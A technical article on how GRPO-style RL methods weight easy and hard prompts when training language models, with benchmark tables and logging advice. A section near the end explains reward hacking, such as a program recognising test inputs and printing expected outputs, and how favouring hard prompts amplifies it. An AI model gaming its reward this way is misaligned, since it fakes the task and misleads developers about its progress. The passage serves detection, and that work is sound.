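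The absolute advantage can also be a misleading signal for the bandit. Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers 0.1 points for using the correct format in three of their four tasks. If every answer in a group is wrong and half have the right format, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes the average absolute advantage 1, the same as for a prompt with half its answers correct.

Chen and colleagues judged SEC by accuracy instead of computing time saved, and compared it with random order on three kinds of puzzles and on mathematics. The puzzle results in the table are for a level harder than any in the training data. All scores come from the best checkpoint of each run.

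| Test | 3B, random | 3B, SEC | 7B, random | 7B, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 47.9% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D (finding rules) | 31.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| MATH500 | 66.8% | 67.2% | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| AMC 2022–23 | 34.5% | 35.1% | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |

SEC won every comparison in the table on the smaller model but lost three of six on the larger one. A fixed order from easy to hard could do much worse than random order. On Countdown problems at the difficulty levels used in training, the smaller model scored 55.1% with the fixed order and 85.9% with random order.

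*Ladders of Thought* (2026) uses the same kind of bandit, but the reward for a category is the model's accuracy on validation problems from that category minus its recent average accuracy on them. This measures progress directly, so a category whose answers vary only in format gets no reward. However, the method requires regular validation runs, and small validation sets make the reward noisy.

### Giving some prompts more rollouts

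A developer can also keep all the prompts and divide the rollouts unevenly among them. Whether this changes the objective depends on how the loss averages the rollouts. With a mean-only baseline, extra rollouts hardly affect a prompt's weight if the loss averages within each prompt's group. If the loss averages over all the rollouts in the batch, a prompt with 32 rollouts counts about four times as much as one with eight.

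The best way to divide rollouts among prompts depends on the objective. Suppose that the gradients of different rollouts are equally long and at right angles to each other, and that the prompt weights w(p) stay fixed. The total noise for a given number of rollouts is then lowest if each prompt's share is proportional to w(p) · √(p(1 − p)). With equal weights, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 should get 0.44 times as many rollouts as one with a pass rate of 0.5. Under the log objective, it should get 4.4 times as many. Sending extra rollouts to hard prompts therefore makes the most sense if the developer also wants those prompts to count for more.

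*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) tests whether the extra rollouts are worth generating. One version keeps sampling a prompt until it has both right and wrong answers, and another only changes the prompts' weights. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B scored 91.7% with the extra sampling, 91.0% with reweighting alone and 90.4% with GRPO. This order is expected, since reweighting can't create a learning signal for prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. But extra sampling beat reweighting by only three or four problems out of 500, so the test hardly settles whether the extra rollouts are worth generating.

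### Hints

When a prompt's pass rate is close to zero, even a large sampling budget may not produce a correct answer. A hint, such as the outline of a solution, can raise the pass rate. For example, at a pass rate of 0.001, less than 1% of groups of eight answers are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect answers. If a hint raises the pass rate to 0.5, over 99% of groups are mixed.

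In SAGE, the model being trained writes its own hints. A hint moves the prompt's pass rate towards 0.5 without changing the verifier or the reward.

A problem with a hint added is a different prompt from the original. The update raises the probability of a correct answer given both the problem and the hint, but the deployed model sees only the problem, so the gain has to carry over to the original prompt through the shared parameters. This is plausible if the hint names a general approach that the model then has to work out. It is less plausible if the hint supplies the difficult step, because the model can learn to rely on it. A rising success rate on hinted prompts therefore doesn't show progress on the original ones, and a developer has to measure the pass rate without hints.

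### When does selection go wrong?

Difficulty estimates go out of date as the model changes. Bae and colleagues compared filters that used the same range of success rates, 0.2 to 0.8, but measured them at different times. Measuring during training gave an average score of 29.8%. Selecting the prompts once before training gave 28.4% with a stronger model as the judge and 26.3% with the starting model, which was no better than plain GRPO. The starting model's estimates were presumably accurate when training began, but training soon changed the model.

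Permanently removing a prompt based on a noisy estimate of its pass rate risks discarding it by mistake. Zhang and Stratos remove a prompt once more than 80% of its answers are correct, which means at least seven of eight. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.6 has about a one in ten chance of meeting this threshold on each visit, and a 43% chance of being removed within five visits. Requiring a prompt to meet the threshold twice in a row, or occasionally returning to removed prompts, would make such mistakes rarer.

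A model may need more practice even on a prompt it has mastered, because later updates can lower its pass rate. Once training has dropped the prompt, the loss no longer corrects the decline. Li's *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a student report for a Stanford course, points to this problem. Li trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with RLOO, and the subtitle summarizes the outcome as "Static Schedules Help, Adaptive Frontiers Forget." A small student project on one kind of puzzle is weak evidence about large runs, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size.

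Broad coverage sometimes beats targeting in larger experiments too. With the 7-billion-parameter model, random order beat SEC on the harder levels of two puzzles and on MATH500. All six of Bae and colleagues' one-sided filters did worse than no filter. Narrow selection also repeats problems. Shi and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, picks the same ones again at the next step if the target difficulty hasn't changed.

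### What do published training recipes do?

Most recipes, including DAPO, Magistral and OLMo 3, cautiously leave silent groups out of the training batches. Kimi k1.5 goes further with prioritized sampling. According to Zhao and colleagues, Polaris, a 2025 recipe, trains in stages, and between stages it runs the current model on the training set and removes problems that have become trivial or are still too hard. In their comparison, Polaris averaged 38.7% accuracy, between GRPO and DEPO, and took 584 GPU-hours, slightly more than either.

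*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) combines two simple rules in a recipe called ScaleRL. The first leaves silent groups out of the loss without replacing them, which avoids further sampling but makes the effective batch smaller. The second tracks each prompt's success rate and, once it reaches 0.9, removes the prompt from all later passes through the data. In the paper's experiments, removing these prompts raised the level at which performance flattened out.

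ScaleRL divides advantages by the batch-wide standard deviation, so the main way it explicitly favors some difficulties over others is by dropping prompts above a pass rate of 0.9. This is much milder than training only on prompts the model solves about half the time, but the model may still forget how to solve the prompts that were dropped.

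## Does giving hard prompts more weight help or harm?

Most published recipes only drop prompts that the model already solves, but several newer methods also give the most weight to prompts it rarely solves. This has worked best for models that start out weak or train for a long time, and on tests that allow many attempts per problem. The evidence is more mixed for single-answer accuracy and for larger models. Verifier mistakes also matter most on the rarely solved prompts that these methods emphasize.

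### Training results for MaxRL

The strongest results come from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which compares MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO in several settings. In one, Tajwar and colleagues generated a million different mazes and trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters for 9,000 steps. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. Both results held however many attempts the test allowed.

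After GRPO or RLOO training, extra attempts at a maze hardly raised the model's chance of solving it, so the model must have solved most mazes either nearly always or nearly never. Such mazes usually produce silent groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, so the model learns little from them. MaxRL training left more mazes that the model solved only some of the time.

In a second setting, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at the end. With GRPO and RLOO, the model also lost much of its original ability to solve problems when given many attempts, while with MaxRL it mostly stayed above its original level.

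In their largest runs, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt, and tested both models on four benchmarks. MaxRL's single-answer accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the original model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs.

The claimed efficiency gain of up to 20 times comes from these runs. It is the ratio between the numbers of answers the trained models must generate to reach the same pass@k, and it ranges from 2.3 to 19.2. This measure assumes a perfect verifier that picks out the correct answer, so it doesn't apply to a user who gets one answer. It can also make a modest difference in accuracy look large. If each doubling of attempts adds one percentage point to pass@k, a lead of just over four points corresponds to a 20-fold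 efficiency gain.

Step size may explain part of MaxRL's lead. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Decugis and colleagues measured gradients 2.8 times as large with MaxRL as with mean-only GRPO, so MaxRL can take larger steps at the same learning rate. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also enlarges its updates, which narrows the gap. But a larger step alone is unlikely to explain MaxRL's better pass@k, since Plyusov and colleagues found that lowering GRPO's learning rate improved pass@256.

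### Is it the hard prompts or the easy ones?

A formula that favors hard prompts over medium ones usually also favors medium prompts over easy ones, so it's hard to tell which change helps. The arithmetic-puzzle runs by Heckel and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they include six formulas. The table gives the large-group weights and approximate final accuracies:

| Formula | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.95 | Final accuracy |
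|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 74% |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 74% |
| Uniform-R (division by the variance) | 21 | 4 | 21 | 74% |
| Plateau-R | 10.5 | 2 | 4.6 | 80% |
| Sqrt-R | 21 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 80% |
| Linear-R | 20 | 2 | 1.05 | 80% |

Uniform-R and Plateau-R both give the hard prompt 5.3 times as much weight as the medium one, but Plateau-R improved on GRPO and Uniform-R didn't. The main difference is that Uniform-R gives easy prompts as much weight as hard ones. All three successful formulas give hard prompts more weight than easy ones. In these runs, extra weight on hard prompts seems to have helped only when easy prompts didn't get the same increase.

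The timing fits this explanation. The six formulas performed about equally for the first 150 to 200 steps, up to roughly 74%. RLOO, GRPO and Uniform-R then leveled off while many puzzles still had low success rates. Heckel and colleagues show three separate runs for Linear-R, so its result is unlikely to be luck.

Linear-R, Plateau-R and Sqrt-R also did better on GSM8K with a Llama-3.1 base model that started below 2% accuracy. The two models that showed no benefit had already had supervised training and started at about 30% and 40%. Heckel and colleagues explain the difference by calculating which weights bring a prompt to a target pass rate soonest. In their calculation, the best weights favor hard prompts when generating rollouts takes most of the compute and success is rare, which it is not for a model that already solves a third of its training problems.

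### Pass@k training

A developer who plans to sample many answers and keep a correct one can train for pass@k directly. The plain pass@8 weight falls almost entirely on hard prompts. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, use a gentler version. Their advantage is

(reward − group mean) · Q / √(R(1 − R))

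where R is the pass@k estimated from the group and Q is the chance that k − 1 other answers drawn from the group are all wrong. The division makes up for much of the decline in Q as the pass rate rises. With k = 8 and large groups, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets about 12 times the weight of one at 0.5.

Decugis and colleagues compared several such formulas by training Qwen 2.5 7B on competitive programming. They seem to list Chen's method as "implicit" pass@k. They also tested their own Power α formula, which multiplies the mean-only advantages by (1 − k/G)^(α−1), where k is the number of correct rollouts in the group. The second and third columns below are large-group calculations, and the third uses the one-parameter model. The last two columns show LiveCodeBench v6 results.

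| Formula | Weight at 0.05 relative to 0.5 | Pass rate with the largest updates | Single-answer accuracy | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only GRPO | 1 | 0.50 | 37.4% | 62.5% |
| Power α = 2 | 1.9 | 0.33 | 40.3% | 66.0% |
| Implicit pass@2 | 2.8 | 0.38 | 39.7% | 65.2% |
| Implicit pass@8 | 12 | 0.16 | 38.0% | 64.7% |
| Plain pass@8 | 89 | 0.11 | 33.8% | 61.1% |

A mild preference for hard prompts did best on both measures, and the extreme preference did worst. The accuracies have standard deviations of one to two and a half points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. Plain pass@8 also learns only from groups with exactly one success, which may partly explain its poor result.

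The gain also took longer to appear. Decugis and colleagues evaluated each run once its results had leveled off, at 20,000 steps for GRPO and 50,000 for Power α = 2.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization divides the training data into groups and tries to improve the group with the highest loss. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply it to groups of prompts with similar recent success rates. Their algorithm, Prompt-GDRO, works like this:

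1. Estimate each prompt's pass@8 from its recent attempts and put the prompt in one of about ten difficulty groups.
2. Keep a running average of the loss in each group.
3. Raise the weight of groups with high average loss, without favoring a group simply because it contains many prompts.
4. Multiply the advantages of each prompt by its group's weight.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with four rollouts per prompt. Prompt-GDRO, the weighting method, raised pass@8 over GRPO by 9.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 13.1% for the 4-billion and 9.0% for the 8-billion. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%. A separate method that leaves the weights unchanged and moves rollouts between groups of prompts gained about as much, 9.2% to 10.6%, so weighting wasn't necessary for a gain of this size.

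It's also unclear how closely Prompt-GDRO's weights follow difficulty. The paper defines the loss from GRPO's advantages plus a KL penalty. The advantages add up to zero across a prompt's rollouts, whether the prompt is easy or hard. When the rollouts come from the current model, the advantage part of the loss is therefore zero on average for every prompt, and only the KL penalty can make one prompt group's loss higher than another's. The advantage part can differ between groups only after the model has been updated since producing the rollouts.

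In the reported runs, most of the weight went to prompts that were hard but sometimes solvable (groups 6 to 8), not to the hardest group. The paper is inconsistent about how the groups are numbered. Its definition numbers them from the lowest pass@8 upward, but a figure caption describes group 0 as solved. The favored prompts had single-answer pass rates of about 0.11 to 0.25 if the definition is right, or about 0.01 to 0.06 if the caption is.

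### Noise

A hard prompt gives a noisier estimate of the direction in which to move the model. The update from a mixed group depends on the contrast between the average gradient of its correct answers and that of its wrong ones. If each rollout's gradient has noise variance v, the average over k correct answers has variance v/k, and the average over the G − k wrong ones has v/(G − k). The variance of the contrast is the sum of the two, or roughly

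v / (G · p(1 − p))

This is 5.3 times as large at a pass rate of 0.05 as at 0.5.

Decugis and colleagues use this to work out how much weight a contrast should get. If contrasts are equally informative at every pass rate p, the best multiplier is inversely proportional to the noise, and so proportional to p(1 − p). Mean-only GRPO already has this multiplier. Emphasizing hard prompts more than this helps only if their contrasts carry more signal. By the paper's calculation, Power α = 3 should replace mean-only GRPO only if the signal is at least 2.25 times as strong at a pass rate of 0.25 as at 0.5, and at least 3.24 times as strong at 0.1.

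Decugis and colleagues say that the true signal at each pass rate is unknown, and they infer it from which formula trains better. On the 7B model, the best results came from formulas with their largest updates at pass rates between 0.3 and 0.5. This is compatible with giving hard prompts some extra weight. For example, power α = 2 has its largest updates at 0.33, yet it gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 almost twice the weight of a medium prompt. MaxRL's largest updates fall below the 0.3 to 0.5 range in the one-parameter model, at a pass rate of about 0.26 with 8 rollouts and 0.17 with 16.

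On the 32-billion-parameter code model, the same emphasis didn't help. Single-answer accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 was 61.2% with Power α = 2 and 62.0% with GRPO. On AIME, the losses were large:

| Formula, 32B model | Weight at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only GRPO | 1, 1, 1 | 58.4% | 46.1% |
| Power α = 2 | 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 | 41.2% | 27.4% |
| Asymmetric Power (2, 2) | 0.91, 0.5, 0.91 | 70.3% | 58.7% |

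Noise on hard prompts is a doubtful explanation for the AIME losses, because Asymmetric Power (the last row) scored far above GRPO while weighting hard prompts, relative to medium ones, almost as heavily as Power α = 2 does. Unlike Power α = 2, it keeps a high weight on easy prompts, and it learns mostly from successes on hard prompts and mostly from failures on easy ones. Neglecting easy prompts may therefore have caused the losses, which is the opposite of what the arithmetic puzzles suggest. The results may differ because the small model in the puzzle runs had almost no skills to forget at the start, while the 32B model had many. This is only a hypothesis, since each AIME test has so few problems.

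Noise becomes more of a problem as training succeeds, because the model solves more prompts and fewer hard ones are left in each batch. A formula that concentrates on hard prompts then averages over fewer useful groups. Decugis and colleagues add that pass@k formulas can favor unsolvable problems, where no success will come, while giving little weight to prompts on which the model is steadily improving.

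For this reason their method FADE relaxes its emphasis during the run. It multiplies advantages by (1 − k/G)^(α−1), with

α = 3(1 − p̂) / (2p̂), limited to between 1 and 3

where p̂ is a moving average of the success rate. While the model solves less than a third of its answers correctly, α stays at 3, and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets 3.6 times the weight of one at 0.5. At an average success rate of 0.5, α is 1.5 and the ratio is 1.4. From 0.6 upward, α is 1 and all prompts have equal weight, apart from the changes FADE makes to the balance between successes and failures.

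On the 7B model, FADE reached 40.7% single-answer accuracy and 68.2% pass@100 on LiveCodeBench v6, slightly above Power α = 2, and leveled off after 30,000 steps instead of 50,000. On the 32B model, it reached 63.1% and 85.3%, compared with 62.0% and 83.7% for GRPO. When Decugis and colleagues removed the changing α, pass@100 fell. Lowering α on a fixed schedule also gave worse pass@10 and pass@100 than adjusting it in response to the model's success rate.

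Developers can also reduce the noise by using more rollouts. Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL's gradient estimates became more stable as the number of rollouts grew, even though larger groups also give hard prompts more weight. Zheng's variance formula shows why noise is a bigger problem in small groups. If we ignore the baseline, the correct answers in a MaxRL group with one correct answer contribute four times as much noise variance as those in a group with four. With plain reinforcement learning, they contribute a quarter as much.

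### Interference between prompts

For any single prompt, pass@1 and pass@k rise together, because both increase with the pass rate. Yet training for pass@k sometimes lowers average pass@1 across prompts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to all prompts sharing the model's parameters. Two prompts interfere negatively if a small update that raises one's pass rate lowers the other's.

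Their condition uses an agreement score for each prompt:

a(x) = ⟨∇p(x), ∇J₁⟩

J₁ is the average pass@1, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree. A negative score means that improving this prompt lowers average pass@1. A small step along the gradient of pass@k, ∇Jₖ, changes average pass@1 in proportion to

⟨∇Jₖ, ∇J₁⟩ = E[w · a] = E[w] · ‖∇J₁‖² + cov(w, a)

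where w = k(1 − p)^(k−1) is the pass@k weight. The first term on the right is never negative, so pass@1 falls only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. This requires the heavily weighted prompts to be the ones whose improvement hurts the rest.

A small example with one parameter shows how this can happen. Suppose that increasing the parameter raises a medium prompt's pass rate, currently 0.5, at a rate of 1, and lowers a hard prompt's, currently 0.05, at a rate of 0.2. Increasing the parameter improves average pass@1, but training on a weighted objective decreases the parameter once the hard prompt has more than five times the medium prompt's weight. The ratio of the hard prompt's weight to the medium prompt's is 2.3 for GRPO in very large groups, 3.0 for MaxRL with 8 rollouts, 5.4 for MaxRL with 16, and 89 for pass@8. GRPO and MaxRL with 8 rollouts therefore raise average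 pass@1, MaxRL with 16 lowers it slightly, and pass@8 lowers it much more.

Barakat and colleagues prove that when the gradients for pass@k and pass@1 conflict, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. They show this in a toy decision problem and illustrate it with language models on mathematics and programming. They also cite results by Walder and Karkhanis in which training for pass@k lowered pass@1 on programming tasks but greatly raised scores when the model had many attempts. The drop in pass@1 matters in practice because many systems can't make repeated attempts or have no reliable way to choose among them.

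In MaxRL's experiments, single-answer accuracy was instead equal to or higher than GRPO's. One reason may be that MaxRL's objective includes pass@1 in full, so its weight never falls below 1. The pass@8 weight is close to zero on medium and easy prompts, so it does almost nothing to preserve accuracy on them when they conflict with hard ones. MaxRL's minimum weight makes a conflict less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the covariance formula applies to its weight too.

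The two findings also concern different time spans, since the condition describes one small step. Among small steps of the same length, a step along the gradient of average pass@1, which weights all training prompts equally, raises average pass@1 on those prompts the most. Zheng's comparison of objectives at equal update length gives the same result if success is measured by pass@1. Any pass@1 gain from favoring hard prompts must therefore come from later steps or from better generalization to new problems. MaxRL fits this pattern on GSM8K, where it starts slowly and takes the lead late in training.

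Training can emphasize hard prompts most strongly early on and relax that emphasis later, as FADE does. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives gradient estimates for any k up to the number of rollouts, so k can change during a run. Lowering k has the same effect as FADE's schedule, and the paper reports that it often gives strong pass@1 along with large pass@k gains.

### False successes

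The discussion so far assumes that the verifier is right. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 2% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are actually wrong then depends heavily on the pass rate:

| True pass rate | Share of answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 66% |
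| 0.001 | 2.1% | 95% |

At a pass rate of 1%, two thirds of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong, and each of these is usually the only accepted answer in its group. A single accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 0.875 under Dr. GRPO, 2.65 under GRPO and 7 under MaxRL. If the verifier accepts four of the eight, each accepted answer gets 0.5, 1 and 1, respectively.

Consider a batch with equal numbers of prompts at pass rates of 0.01 and 0.5. Wrong answers then receive the following share of all positive advantage:

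| | Groups of 8 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 9% | 9% |
| GRPO | 11% | 18% |
| MaxRL | 20% | 45% |

Larger groups, the usual remedy for noise, make this worse under GRPO and MaxRL because they strengthen the emphasis on hard prompts.

Whether these mistakes bias training depends on whether the verifier accepts some wrong answers more often than others. If it accepts any wrong answer with the same 2% probability, the acceptance rate is p + 0.02(1 − p), and its gradient is 0.98 · ∇p. False successes then add noise, but the average update still points in the direction that raises the true pass rate. They also reduce the weight on hard prompts, because the formulas use the acceptance rate instead of the true pass rate. At a true pass rate of 1%, the log objective's weight is 34 instead of 100.

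Systematic verifier mistakes are worse than random ones. Suppose the verifier always accepts one particular wrong answer, and the model gives that answer 2% of the time and the right answer 1% of the time. Training then widens the wrong answer's lead, just as it widens a common correct answer's lead over a rare one. In a simple model with a separate score for every answer and many other wrong answers, the true pass rate has fallen from 1% to about 0.2% by the time the verifier accepts 90% of the model's answers. With exact gradients, giving the prompt more weight makes the same changes happen faster.

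Mislabeled problems cause this kind of systematic error. If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts only one particular wrong answer, which a capable model seldom gives. The problem therefore looks hard even if the model can solve it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 problems have wrong reference answers, and the model solves 100 of the correctly labeled ones less than 5% of the time. If the verifier also accepts the model's answers to each mislabeled problem less than 5% of the time, the mislabeled problems make up 3% of the data but 23% of the problems that look hardest.

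As the model improves, it learns to solve the correctly labeled prompts, so those that still have low success rates are increasingly mislabeled. A method that keeps raising the weight of unsolved prompts, as a worst-group objective does by design, will therefore put more and more weight on mislabeled ones.

Unsolvable problems do less damage if the verifier never accepts any answer to them. Under GRPO or MaxRL, a group with no accepted answers produces no gradient, so these problems waste rollouts without changing the model. Linear-R and Plateau-R penalize all-wrong groups, so with those methods an unsolvable problem adds noise to the gradient each time it is sampled.

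The simplest way to limit the harm while still favoring hard prompts is to cap their weight. Developers can also check by hand the prompts whose success rate stays just above zero while similar prompts improve. Requiring two accepted answers before a group counts would help against random verifier mistakes, but not against a wrong reference answer, because the verifier accepts every answer that matches it. This requirement would also discard most of the real successes on very hard prompts. If the true pass rate is 1% and the verifier makes no errors, only about 3% of the groups of eight that contain a correct answer contain two or more.

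These calculations show how errors and weights combine, but not how much accuracy real runs lose. Researchers could measure that loss by corrupting a known fraction of the reference answers, training with Dr. GRPO, GRPO and MaxRL at matched update sizes, and scoring the models against the original answers. Repeating this with each formula at several error rates would separate the effect of the weighting from the general harm of bad labels.

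### Shortcuts that work on many prompts

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a program might recognize the test inputs and print the expected outputs without computing them. Unlike a wrong reference answer, such a shortcut can work on many prompts at once.

Suppose the model tries a shortcut in 1% of its rollouts and the verifier always accepts it. If 50% of rollouts on a prompt are genuinely correct, the shortcut accounts for 2% of the rewarded rollouts. If only 1% are genuinely correct, it accounts for half, and at 0.1% it accounts for 91%.

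The prompt weight then determines how much these rollouts count. In the model with a separate score for every answer, the expected push on an accepted answer is its probability, times the chance that a rollout fails, times the prompt weight. The table compares the push on the shortcut from a prompt with an honest pass rate of 0.001 with the push on honest solutions from a prompt with an honest pass rate of 0.5:

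| Formula | Push on the shortcut relative to the push on honest solutions |
|---|---|
| RLOO | 4% |
| MaxRL, groups of 8 | 14% |
| Log objective | 190% |

Shared parameters can make the problem worse. A shortcut may look much the same on every problem, so its gradients may point in similar directions, while honest solutions to different hard problems require different reasoning and their gradients may have little in common. If 64 gradients of equal length point in the same direction, their sum is eight times as long as the sum of 64 gradients at right angles to each other. A shortcut learned on hard prompts can then spread to prompts the model used to solve honestly.

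Equal weights don't prevent this, because they also reinforce a successful shortcut, only more slowly, and it can still dominate if the run is long enough. The more fundamental remedy is a verifier that rejects the shortcut, for instance by running programs on hidden inputs that change each time the prompt is used. But developers can't anticipate every shortcut, and a milder emphasis on hard prompts gives them more time to notice one before it dominates.

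A rising success rate on hard prompts doesn't show whether the model is learning or hacking the reward, because the verifier counts both as success. A benchmark that uses the same verifier has the same problem. Developers need a second check that isn't part of the training reward, such as reading a sample of newly successful answers or running stricter tests on them. This check is most valuable on prompts whose success rate suddenly rises from near zero, because a shortcut would supply most of the reward there.

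## How can one tell which prompts are driving a training run?

A developer can use pass rates measured before training to predict each difficulty band's share of the update, then check the prediction against the rewards and gradients logged during the run. The developer needs to measure separately how much each band improves the model, because a band can supply most of the gradient and still improve the model only a little.

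### A forecast before training

1. Draw a few hundred prompts at random from the training set.
2. Sample rollouts for each from the starting model, with the temperature and length limit that training will use.
3. Sort the prompts into bands by pass rate and count them.
4. Multiply each count by the method's update size at that pass rate and at the planned group size.
5. Divide by the total to get each band's share.

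In an invented set of 1,000 prompts, each prompt has a pass rate of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95. In the one-parameter model with groups of eight, GRPO's average update sizes at these pass rates are 0.026, 0.117, 0.464 and 0.117, respectively. The 200 medium prompts, with a pass rate of 0.5, therefore contribute 200 × 0.464 = 92.8 out of a total of 159.3, or 58%. Under the log objective, the update size is 1 − p, where p is the pass rate, so the 300 hardest prompts, with a pass rate of 0.01, contribute 297 out of 602, or 49%.

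| Pass rate | Prompts | GRPO, groups of 8 | MaxRL, groups of 8 | Log objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 5% | 11% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 15% | 30% | 32% |
| 0.50 | 200 | 58% | 52% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 22% | 8% | 2% |

MaxRL approaches the log objective only when groups are very large. A developer who used the last column to plan a MaxRL run with groups of eight rollouts would expect half of the update to come from the hardest band, but only about a tenth would.

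This set has an average pass rate of 0.40, but only a fifth of its prompts are of medium difficulty. Real training sets can also have few medium prompts. Decugis and colleagues plotted the solve rates of individual prompts at several points in training and found that most were close to 0 or 1 for both of their models.

Noise in the measured pass rates can distort the forecast. If the developer samples eight rollouts per prompt, about 410 of the 1,000 prompts will show no correct answer. With a measured pass rate of zero, the formula predicts that these prompts will have no influence, yet under GRPO they would supply about 15% of the total update the next time the model trains on them. The developer can correct for this by sorting the prompts with one set of rollouts and calculating the update sizes from a second set.

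The forecast also goes out of date as the model learns. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* compares a calculated share of all-correct groups with the share logged in the original DAPO run. With one fitted constant for the speed of learning, the calculation explains 92% of the variation in the logged curve, but a generic curve that rises and levels off explains 98%. The formula can't predict how fast the model learns, so repeating the measurement at later checkpoints is safer than extrapolating from the first one.

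### What to log during the run

The most useful record is the number of correct answers, k, in each group, stored with the prompt's identifier, its task and its band from the forecast. One can calculate the group's multiplier under any of the formulas from k and the group size G, such as √(k(G − k))/G for GRPO, without knowing the true pass rate. If the reward has several parts, each needs its own record, because a length or format term can give the answers in a group different rewards even when all of them are wrong.

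Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, recommends logging all-right and all-wrong groups separately. A growing number of all-right groups means the data has become too easy, and a large number of all-wrong groups means it is too hard. The combined figure can't distinguish the two. For example, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found tied rewards in 53.6% of steps early in a run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, and in 61.8% late in the run. The increase would be a sign of success if it came from newly solved prompts, but the combined figure doesn't show whether it did.

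A single batch is an unreliable guide to which prompts are driving a run, so it is better to average over many steps. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K in two runs that differed only in their random seed. Between the start and end of training, the number of rollouts that carried a gradient, out of 256 in each batch, fell from 184 to 144 in one run and rose from 112 to 168 in the other.

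Without such a log, the cause of a failure can stay unknown. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts, so the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suspect that most of the original groups had tied rewards, since a model told to be safe may refuse a harmful request all eight times. But they didn't report how many groups had zero advantages, so this is a plausible guess.

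### Why can a flat reward curve mislead?

Suppose the model always solves 60% of the training prompts, never solves 30%, and has a pass rate of 0.3 on the remaining 10%. The average reward is 0.63. If training raises the pass rate on that last group to 0.5, the average rises only to 0.65. With batches of 128 prompts, random sampling of prompts shifts the average by about 0.04 from step to step. The reward curve therefore looks flat even though the model is learning from every prompt it can learn from.

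The curve also looks flat if the middle group disappears and all learning stops. A developer may read this as convergence even though the model still fails 30% of the prompts. The developer can use the counts to distinguish the two cases, because in the first case 10% of the prompts still produce mixed groups, and the number of correct answers to those prompts is rising.

Verma describes both kinds of run. In one, the model could not solve the task, so every answer in every group was wrong and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. In the other, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, and about 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma had decided to stop that run, but then found that the model was improving steadily on the steps with mixed groups. These are one engineer's cases, but they show why a rule for stopping a run should depend on mixed groups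 and not on the average reward.

The loss is no better as a guide. A KL penalty can keep it moving when every advantage is zero.

### How many prompts does a batch really contain?

When some prompts have much larger weights than others, the batch behaves like a smaller one. Kish's effective sample size, which comes from survey statistics, estimates how much smaller:

effective number of prompts = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

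The effective number of prompts is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four prompts with equal weights give 4. Weights of 20, 2, 1 and 1, roughly those of one hard, one medium and two nearly solved prompts under the log objective, give 24²/406, or about 1.4. The update then depends mostly on the hard prompt, so any peculiarity in that prompt's sampled answers strongly affects the model.

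This can be applied to a logged batch by using each group's multiplier as its weight and counting silent groups as zero. For the invented set above, a batch of 128 prompts with groups of eight contains about 50 mixed groups on average. The effective number of prompts is about 48 under GRPO and 38 under MaxRL. Most of the drop from 128 comes from silent groups, and MaxRL lowers the number further by giving more weight to hard prompts.

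A low effective number of prompts is a warning about noise, but the weights may still be right. Decugis and colleagues multiply this number by the average signal-to-noise ratio of the weighted prompts, so more informative prompts can make up for having fewer of them. The number also treats prompts as independent, so ten near-copies of one problem count as ten.

### Measuring the gradient of a band

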